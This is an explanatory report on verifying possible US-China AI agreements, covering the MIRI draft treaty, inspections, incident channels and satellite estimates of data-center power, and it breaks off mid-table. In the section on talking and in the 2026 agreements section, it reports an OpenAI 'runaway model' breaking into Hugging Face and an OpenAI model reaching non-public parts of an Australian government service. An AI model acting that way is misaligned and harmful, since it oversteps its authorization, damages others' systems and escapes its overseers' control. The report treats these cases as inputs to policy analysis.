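Satellites would still provide much of the verification, since even public images show the transmission lines that serve the largest sites. A state could bury the lines, but digging the trench would take a long time and be visible.

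After an analyst finds an unexplained power line, the difficulty is working out what it supplies, because aluminum smelters and desalination plants use about as much electricity as data centers. MIRI's team suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure nobody had converted it into a data center. In a large country this could use up the year's 20 challenge inspections, unless the parties arranged smelter visits separately. Under a remote-only agreement nobody could visit, so suspicion about a smelter might remain for as long as it existed.

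Errors would have serious consequences, because the draft allows parties to respond to a violation by sabotaging or bombing a data center, after sanctions and other measures. A government considering a strike would want better evidence than a heat reading, and the accused government would want a way to clear itself.

### Why the draft goes down to 16 chips

Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts, at the earlier estimate of roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. The construction moratorium in the previous section began at 50 megawatts, more than 2,000 times as much power as sixteen H100s need.

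The MIRI draft rates how useful different methods would be for finding clusters of various sizes in another country. The table below gives its ratings for two of those methods and its estimates of how soon each cluster could break the ban on training. The power figures are rough and assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Inspections |
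|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Some use, but unreliable | Very useful |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | No use | Very useful |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | No use | Some use, but unreliable |

The case for inspectors is strongest for clusters of 1,000 and 100 chips. These could be used to break the ban within days or months, and satellites would probably miss them. Even inspectors are unreliable at finding clusters of 16 chips, because they have to know which of a country's many buildings to enter. For clusters that small, MIRI's team would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market.

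The team's timetable reflects this difficulty. The text of the agreement gives parties 120 days to register every covered cluster, but an appendix on locating chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. The appendix starts monitoring of clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day.

Relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, so starting with the largest clusters would quickly bring most chips under monitoring. This supports coarse limits, because the sites that satellites can find also hold most of the computing power.

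Another argument for coarse limits was that a hidden 50-megawatt site would add only 1 percent to one side's total. MIRI's team rejects this reasoning, arguing that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

A government that fears falling behind a rival can measure hidden chips as a share of the total, and it can tolerate 1 percent being hidden. But if it fears that a single developer could build an AI nobody can control, it needs to know whether a hidden site is large enough to build one. A 50-megawatt site could hold about 36,000 H100s, enough to break the draft's ban in about eight hours.

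The need for inspectors also depends on where the ceiling is set. With a ban at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, every time in the table would be 100 times longer. A thousand H100s would need more than three years to exceed the limit, and 10,000 would need about four months. Satellites could then find most of the hidden clusters that mattered. The argument over inspectors is therefore partly about how much computing power would be dangerous. MIRI's team admits that nobody knows, and it chose a low number for that reason.

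A higher ceiling on training compute would not help with known data centers, because satellites can't show whether a site is training models or doing other work. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could reach even a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 12 days.

Inspectors couldn't stop a government that decided to break out openly. MIRI's team acknowledges that as long as the chips exist, a state could expel the inspectors and begin training soon afterwards. If the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the benefits of existing AI would be lost too. The draft instead requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A state intent on breakout would presumably ignore this requirement, but expelling the inspectors would at least warn the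 other parties. Under a remote-only agreement, a state could switch existing data centers to a forbidden training run without giving that warning.

### Which stage would come first

Governments probably won't adopt all of this at once. An appendix to the MIRI draft describes one possible six-stage path from the present to the full agreement, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

In Stage One, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin tracking AI chips and research, make limited declarations about them, and fund work on verification. The appendix gives no method for verifying the promises, and satellites couldn't do it, since a cyberattack leaves nothing to photograph.

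Stage Two adds secure communication channels and yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. Each side also warns the other before very large training runs. A government could use its own satellite images to help check the disclosed sites and capacities, but not the warnings about training runs.

Negotiations on the training ban and chip consolidation begin only in Stage Three, while the two countries test ways to verify how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in Stage Four, and the last two stages cover preparing for superintelligence and eventually building it safely. The appendix gives no dates.

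Even the staged version of the MIRI draft has no period in which the parties limit construction or power and check the limit by satellite. It goes from disclosures to a ban with inspectors, and AI development could continue unrestricted in between. A construction moratorium could fit between the second and third stages, after the parties have exchanged site lists and while they test the harder verification methods.

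MIRI's team comes closer to the idea of an agreement verified by national technical means alone in discussing chip registration. It considers having parties declare clusters above 100,000 H100s within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later, as the parties get better at finding them. It compares this to the 1963 test ban, which also left out what was hard to detect. Outside observers could do much of the checking in the first step. The team worries that a slower schedule would give states more time to hide their remaining chips.

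If Anyone Builds It is more skeptical of gradual approaches. In a footnote to its treaty, it advises governments against first taking smaller steps that keep open the option of halting AI development later, on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. According to the same footnote, MIRI's technical team is working on proposals for governments that choose smaller steps anyway.

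### How soon the tools could be ready

Demanding inspection from the start makes sense only if inspectors would have something reliable to work with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mainly by RAND researchers, compares six ways of checking that governments and companies follow rules on AI. It covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so it is less strict about size than the MIRI draft. It suggests that states might start at hundreds of thousands of chips.

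| Method | What it could show | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip has done | Trusted chips, so insecure ones may need replacing | Serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices attached to the servers | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Sensors in the data center and a separate trusted cluster | Needs research and manufacturing |
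| Whistleblower programs | Any kind of violation | Staff who can report safely | Close to ready |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Permission to question staff | Close to ready |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Possibly none from the other state | In use already |

The paper lists satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six methods. The hope is that each of the six, once complete, could verify compliance by itself, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The first three depend on technology that engineers have yet to build or test properly, and according to the paper, states could probably get around them until there is substantial progress. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

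MIRI's team is similarly cautious. Drawing on a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, it expects chip features secure enough to deter a capable state to take another two to five years to develop. Producing new chips with those features would take longer, though the team is optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if officials already knew where they were. Until then, a data center would need inspectors on site or would have to keep its chips switched off.

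### If governments refuse

Advocates of coarse limits can accept nearly all of this and still object that governments may refuse such access for years. MIRI's team concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist. It also lists the agreement's drawbacks, including giving up the American lead in AI and the risk that inspections could expose sensitive information.

The access it describes would let Chinese officials enter an American company's data center, review the code and data for its next model, and decide whether the company could train it. American officials would have the same powers in China. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure.

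Military and intelligence data centers are harder still. Many have more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power, and their owners may not want any foreign monitoring. The MIRI draft proposes lighter physical access for these sites, which its team recognizes other parties might consider unfair. The lighter access is also an obvious weakness, because a secret project inside a military facility is one of the dangers that led the team to look beyond satellites.

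Engineers may eventually ease the problem with devices that confirm compliance without revealing code or data, which is the aim of much of the research in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But an agreement that depends on those devices would have to wait for them, and until then AI companies would face no international limit.

MIRI's team wants to avoid delay because it expects chips to spread to more places, and it warns that governments may begin to build secret facilities as they recognize the stakes. Some preparations it recommends would suit either side of this argument, such as sharing the locations of large data centers and funding pilot projects that use satellite data for verification.

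Progress in algorithms gives both sides a reason to hurry. Suppose a dangerous model currently takes a cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that MIRI's team thinks intelligence services could probably find. If that number keeps falling by a factor of three each year, about 1,100 chips will be enough in two years and 370 in three. That supports agreeing on something soon, even if it is crude. But a limit on large buildings would also become less effective each year. Slowing progress in algorithms would require a ban on research, which satellites can't verify.

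## The case for exchanging information before setting any limit

Both positions so far depend on the United States and China wanting a limit on AI. Some analysts and officials doubt that either government wants one. They consider a limit premature, because a rival would refuse it or because it would cost too much. They would have the two governments start by sharing more information, through a hotline, notices of serious AI incidents, or declarations of large data centers and training runs. Washington and Beijing have already taken some steps in this direction.

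### Why governments might refuse a cap

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) gives some reasons. Great powers have shown little interest in new arms control, and neither government knows how much military advantage AI will bring. A government can't easily judge a limit if it doesn't know what it would be giving up.

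American officials also worry about falling behind. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". Anyone who believes that will see a construction freeze as a huge gamble. President Trump told reporters on 20 November that communities should make data center developers pay, but added "Don't shut them off", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

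Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing frontier AI development while also blocking chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing would probably judge such a proposal by its effect on the competition as well as on safety. Beijing would probably judge a construction moratorium that preserved an American lead the same way.

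### What talking can achieve

Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and make them more transparent to each other. War on the Rocks traces them to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. American officials used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centers' role to cyber crises. But governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

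A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggests how an incident notice could help. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* reports that the company didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed that its own runaway model had done it. The newsletter also quotes Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying that people would have considered it cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. With a working channel, Beijing could tell Washington that such an attack was unordered before American officials drew their own conclusion.

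But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same notice. A notice would be more convincing if it included details the other side could check, such as which machines the model had used.

Sheehan sees a slower benefit in regular talks, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and officials would compare how they test for dangers, such as a model that can evade human control. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Without such contact, he argues, leaders will assume the other side is ignoring safety to win. Officials can use talks to judge whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger, though not to prove that they will keep their promises.

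### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). On 20 September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, American officials proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept export controls on chips out of those talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

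Both governments published the result of the visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. They agree on the substance, which is a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version kept "AI". The White House said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while the Chinese government said "in" November.

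According to War on the Rocks, the September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, warned in a post that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The incident channel wasn't yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), relaying a Reuters report, said the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. There was no public sign later that month that the channel had opened.

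The two governments also haven't said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It isn't clear whether a similar incident involving a Chinese service would have called for an alert.

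Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that the United States and China start by agreeing on definitions. The two countries would also use the proposed forum to share information routinely, set procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model the forum on existing talks between the two militaries about safety at sea, and think such talks last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. Each government would also need agencies that can test models and act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without such agencies, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

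Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

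It is also unclear how much human involvement would be enough. An officer might only have to approve a whole operation, or might have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Satellites wouldn't help, because a missile launch looks the same from orbit whether a person or a machine ordered it.

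Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or date. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His apparent change of mind suggests that today's refusal of limits may not be permanent.

### Daley's bargain: warning without a cap

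Daley describes an agreement that would be a step between these talks and a limit. The United States and China would forbid any training run above a set amount of computing unless its developer declared it in advance and let monitors follow it. Companies could still train models as large as they liked, but the other country would know in advance and have time to respond.

National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical body run jointly by the two governments would receive selected records and compare them with lists of chips and the results of other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for controlled access to the site. The two sides would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

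Both governments might want to exchange information if neither expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance. A surprise could force the country that was behind into an expensive emergency program, and each might give up some secrecy to avoid that. But Daley accepts that if a lead in AI could be decisive, the leading country would have little reason to warn anyone. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter describes such a race. A government that took it literally might refuse Daley's bargain as firmly as a cap.

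A warning also has to arrive before the model is finished. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, a very large cluster could complete a huge training run in under two weeks, so a monthly report could come too late. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. The system would still miss some advances, because developers can get new abilities from an existing model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

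### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The monitors in this scheme would learn things unrelated to compliance. Suppose a company reports each week only whether it is carrying out a declared training run. After a year, the monitors would know how long its runs last and how often it starts them. By combining the reports with satellite images, hiring records and power data, they might also be able to estimate when its next model was due.

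Daley's answer is a requirement he calls "filterability". The system itself must separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, because a promise that inspectors will ignore secrets isn't enough. The inspected side must also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test how much leaks when monitors repeat a question many times or combine the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole agreement could withstand a determined government.

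Without filterability, better tools can make a deal less likely. Suppose new software lets monitors detect forbidden training from very little data. The same software could extract more secrets from that data, so the inspected government hands over less. Its rival is then less sure about compliance and asks for more access, which the inspected government finds even more threatening. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. Daley adds that governments also have to worry about future tools, since a rival can store today's records and reanalyze them later.

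Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off, but here improving the monitor can also make it worse. A remote-only agreement partly avoids the trade-off because the watched state hands over no records from inside its data centers.

### More access for less restraint

An agreement without a cap isn't necessarily easier to accept. Daley's bargain would let both countries keep building and training, but it requires records from inside data centers and sometimes visits. A construction moratorium would restrain both countries much more, but neither would have to let inspectors in.

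| Arrangement | What it restrains | Access it needs | What satellites could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Nothing | None | Almost nothing |
| Declarations of large data centers | Nothing | None | Whether visible sites match the list |
| Declared and monitored training runs | Secret training, but not its size | Records from data centers, and sometimes visits | Whether a site looks large enough for the run |
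| Construction moratorium | New building | None | Whether large new sites appear |

A government that mainly wants to protect its secrets might find a temporary moratorium easier to accept than Daley's monitors, while one that mainly wants to keep growing would prefer the monitors, or only a hotline.

Exchanging information does not by itself limit how much computing either country uses. Two governments could exchange accurate reports for years while each built as fast as it could. The reports might even speed them up if one country learned that its rival was about to start a training run much larger than any before. Sheehan expects better awareness to calm the race, and it might if officials learn that the other side tests its models carefully. Learning that the other side is far ahead would probably have the opposite effect.

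Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. MIRI's team fears that a single training run could produce an AI nobody can control, so in its view advance notice of that run would help only if someone then stopped it.

### Checking a list of sites when there is no cap

Satellites could be useful before any limit exists. Suppose each government listed its AI data centers above 100 megawatts. If one government found a large site in satellite images that was missing from the other's list, it could ask for an explanation through the new dialogue. The omission would break a promise to declare such sites, but it wouldn't put the country over any limit, so both sides could treat the first few mistakes as practice.

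A government would also have less reason to lie than under a cap, because declaring a site wouldn't use up an allowance. It might still hide military data centers, or worry that the list would help an enemy choose targets. It could also exaggerate by listing a building with no chips in it.

The exchange could also test how well satellites find sites. Before seeing the other side's list, each government would write down every site it had found on its own. If American analysts had found 45 of the 50 sites on the Chinese list, they would know they had missed a tenth of the sites China was willing to declare. They would presumably miss a larger share of the sites it wanted to hide, but the comparison would still help them decide whether they could enforce a ceiling on the number of large sites.

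The agenda that Bessent described on 10 November included ways of testing models, human control of AI and incident alerts, but not lists of data centers. Exchanging those lists would reveal more than a hotline does, though much less than Daley's monitoring. Governments can also accept a limit before they finish exchanging information. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed the partial nuclear test ban in the same year.

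## How well satellites can find and measure AI data centers

A limit on buildings or power is useful only if the other side can check it from above. An analyst has to find a site, recognize it as a data center, estimate its capacity and work out what its owner does with it. Public analysts can usually recognize a large AI data center once they know where to look, and most of their power estimates are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. They rarely find a site without a tip, and they can't tell from images what the computers are doing.

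Most of the public evidence comes from the Federation of American Scientists study and from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the nonprofit research institute's database of large AI data centers. The two aren't fully independent, because the trained imagery analyst who wrote the study had also worked on Epoch's images. Both rely on satellite images that anyone can buy. American and Chinese intelligence agencies presumably have sharper images and take them more often, so they should do better, though it is hard to say by how much.

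### Recognizing a data center

The Federation's study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It describes the features that an analyst can generally see when each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground, although the analyst would need a sharper image to see some small fans.

| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building on the site, often with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar, but have trucks and loading areas around the edges |
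| Substation | An open gray lot with transformers and steel frames | It may be indoors, as in the United Arab Emirates, or serve a neighbor |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the hall | They have few distinctive features of their own |
| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their power from plants elsewhere |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans on top | Air-cooled sites don't need them |
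| Air-cooled chillers | Container-like boxes with many small fans | The fans are distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters |

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because no single feature proves much but the combination distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories. Cooling equipment is especially helpful because AI data centers use an exceptional amount of power in a small volume, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains.

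Epoch also uses cooling to tell AI buildings from ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that only two of the three zones at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia have the cooling capacity Epoch associates with AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expressed doubt that satellites could support this distinction. Epoch may well be right about this campus, but it gives no figure for how often such judgments are correct.

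Some sites don't fit the pattern. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's description of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as a mixture of weatherproof tents, shared facilities and traditional data center buildings. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings and can be recognized only by the cables coming out.

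### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists study tested these ideas on two sites. One was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced on 15 October 2024. Khazna said it had already broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before the announcement confirmed this. The image, with pixels ten meters wide, showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil.

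Later announcements were less reliable. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed large stretches of bare ground still without foundations. The apparent steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company had also promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the later date was more realistic.

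The Ajman case shows that satellites can correct a company's account of its own progress. A treaty monitor would more often worry about a state understating its progress, but the same kind of imagery would work for that too. But the study started from a known site. In May 2024, before the announcement, the only signs of development were two fenced yards and some temporary storage units near a housing project, so few people would have guessed that a data center was coming.

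The second case was a working site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 AI chips. The local utility had published a satellite image labeling one substation as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150 megawatts. A third substation was about the same size as the planned one, so the study inferred that it could supply about 150 megawatts too. The utility's figures supported this inference, but it depended on a label that a foreign utility might not provide. Epoch's estimate from the cooling equipment had a much wider range, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

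The case most like a treaty violation also occurred at Colossus. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Checking was easy because the limit was a simple number and the turbines stood outdoors. The first photographs were taken from a hired airplane, but according to the study, a satellite could probably have counted the turbines too.

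According to the study, satellite images are better for following construction than operations, because little changes outside once a building is finished. The interior is also briefly visible during construction, when the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go. Clouds can block the view, and an analyst may mistake a neighbor's substation for part of the site. Recent high-resolution images can cost thousands of dollars each, which is a lot for a researcher but little for a government.

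### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity mainly from its cooling equipment, in these steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, then count the units and measure their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products.
3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computers.
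4. Multiply the IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for most others, to get the power capacity of the whole facility.
5. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, to get the number of chips.

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips are rated at 1,000 watts each. Epoch multiplies chip power by 1.74 for many types of server, so each chip needs 1,740 watts and the site could hold about 57,000 of them. If each chip is twice as fast as an H100, that comes to roughly 115,000 H100-equivalents.

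The factor-of-two uncertainty mentioned in press coverage refers to cooling capacity. According to Epoch's documentation, the true capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's prediction, judging from product specifications. Errors in practice have been smaller. The model was nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases where Epoch had a separate estimate, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

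These figures may overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. Even a correct cooling figure doesn't establish how much power the computers use, because a building can apparently have far more cooling than they need. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each of the site's AI buildings at only 79 megawatts.

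The largest error Epoch describes came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch used its cooling-tower model on Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units were actually air-cooled condensers. More pictures wouldn't have fixed this, since the analyst would have made the same mistake with each one.

Other sources help catch such mistakes. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some came from direct reports of power capacity rather than images. A government monitoring a secretive rival would have fewer such reports, and on-site power plants can make the remaining evidence harder to interpret.

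### What remains of Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they thought it was difficult to work out the number of chips, their type or a site's power consumption from the images.

Epoch AI's work has largely answered the doubt about measuring power, at least for big sites with visible cooling. However, it measures capacity, and Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

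Estimates of a site's chips are still uncertain because satellites can't photograph chips through a roof. Epoch usually infers the type from which chips the owner has been buying, assuming that they go into service about three months after sale. The estimated number of chips then depends on that guess. Two Chinese sites with almost the same IT power show how much the chip type matters. Horinger has 170 megawatts and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has 169 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts its computing at only 32,000 H100-equivalents because it apparently uses a slower Nvidia chip, the H20. An analyst who assumed the wrong chip could misjudge a site's computing by a factor of two or more, even with a perfect estimate of its power.

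A limit on power avoids this problem because it doesn't require counting chips. Heim and Pilz's remaining doubts are therefore a stronger objection to a limit on computing than to a limit on power.

### Finding a site without a tip

Epoch usually learns of a site from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, and then examines it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus.

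Data centers are much easier to find when the search covers a county rather than a whole country. According to the Federation's study, even very large data centers may not be feasible to identify from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. The study describes automated detection as mostly conceptual so far, partly because a detection model would need a great many example images.

Automated searches of whole countries can work for objects that look distinctive. Blockport's *China maps 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 turbines with AI* reports that researchers at Peking University and Alibaba trained a neural network to find solar and wind installations across 1,915 Chinese counties. Solar panels look similar, and there are hundreds of thousands of sites to learn from. Large AI data centers are rarer and more varied, so the same method would probably produce many false alarms. Analysts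 could still check each result by eye, especially if they were only looking for gigawatt sites.

Epoch's coverage does not measure how many sites satellites can find. In November 2025, Epoch estimated that its database covered 15 percent of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, as quoted by 404 Media. TechSpot mistakenly reported the 15 percent as the share in obscure, hidden facilities.

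Epoch AI put that share at 45 percent on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and is still adding more, so this figure isn't the share a worldwide search would find. The rise from 15 to 45 percent in a year shows what a small team can do with public sources, but not how many sites a determined government would miss.

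The coverage is also heavily American. Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, including 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to make the list more balanced. Even so, Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch's data, found only three Chinese sites among the 86 then in the database. It attributes the low count to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of construction in China.

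Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 113,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the largest American site. MIRI's team thought smugglers alone had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so much of China's computing is probably elsewhere. An American government considering a remote-only agreement would want to know whether it is in sites too small to stand out or in large ones that no journalist or company has mentioned.

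### Telling what a site is doing

Satellite images give some clues about whether a data center is running. Epoch concluded that Horinger's first building was operating by June 2025 because it looked finished and some of its cooling fans showed colored streaks. A moving fan leaves these streaks because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments. Nine months later, water vapor above the towers suggested that the building was still in use. Parked cars were part of the evidence at another Horinger building. In Omaha, Epoch sometimes had to assume that a building was operating because several months had passed since its roof went on.

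Heat images may improve on this. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can take them with pixels 3.5 meters wide, fine enough to pick out a building. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promotes such images as a way to check whether a data center has opened on schedule, but SatVu sells the images.

Analysts cannot tell from heat alone what a site's computers are used for. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a Bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, a town with a 700-megawatt mine. The computers there give off heat much as AI chips do. Even when analysts are sure a site is for AI, they may not know who is using it, because AI companies often rent computing power under secret arrangements. It is even harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers'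 questions.

### How early a gigawatt site would show

Under a construction moratorium, the observer needs to notice a new site in time to object, and build times allow a fair amount of time for this. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives build times of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch tracks. At Horinger, the first building was operating 20 months after land clearing began, and in Omaha this took more than two years.

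Even free satellite images show cleared land, but the cooling equipment that would identify a data center is installed only after the roof. At Omaha's second building, three cooling towers were in place less than four months before Epoch judged that the building was operating. At the third, two towers had fans about eight months before the estimated opening. An observer who waited to see cooling equipment might therefore have only a few months' warning.

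The observer would usually have more warning of a gigawatt site than that, because companies build such sites in stages. At 147 megawatts per building, a site like Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt with its seventh building. The observer could recognize the first one or two and watch the others go up. Press reports often appear even earlier. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes reports, dating back to summer 2026, of a Chinese site of about 1 gigawatt that might partly open in late 2027 or early 2028.

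So observers would probably find a new gigawatt site before long, and a government would have many months to respond before it reached full power. The illustrative moratorium, however, starts at 50 megawatts, the bottom of the range the Federation's study examined. Epoch says the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing. A monitor using public images would be much less reliable near the threshold than at a gigawatt. New halls at a known site would be easier to detect, since the monitor would already have earlier images to compare.

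### Reading 0.8 gigawatts against a 1-gigawatt cap

Suppose an analyst estimates that a site has 0.8 gigawatts of total power capacity. With a factor-of-two error, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 gigawatts, or from less than half the cap to well over it. The table applies this reasoning to each of Epoch's error ranges.

| Error range | True capacity if the estimate is 0.8 GW | Estimate that would show a breach | Estimate that would show compliance |
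|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2, from product specifications | 0.40–1.60 GW | Above 2 GW | Below 0.5 GW |
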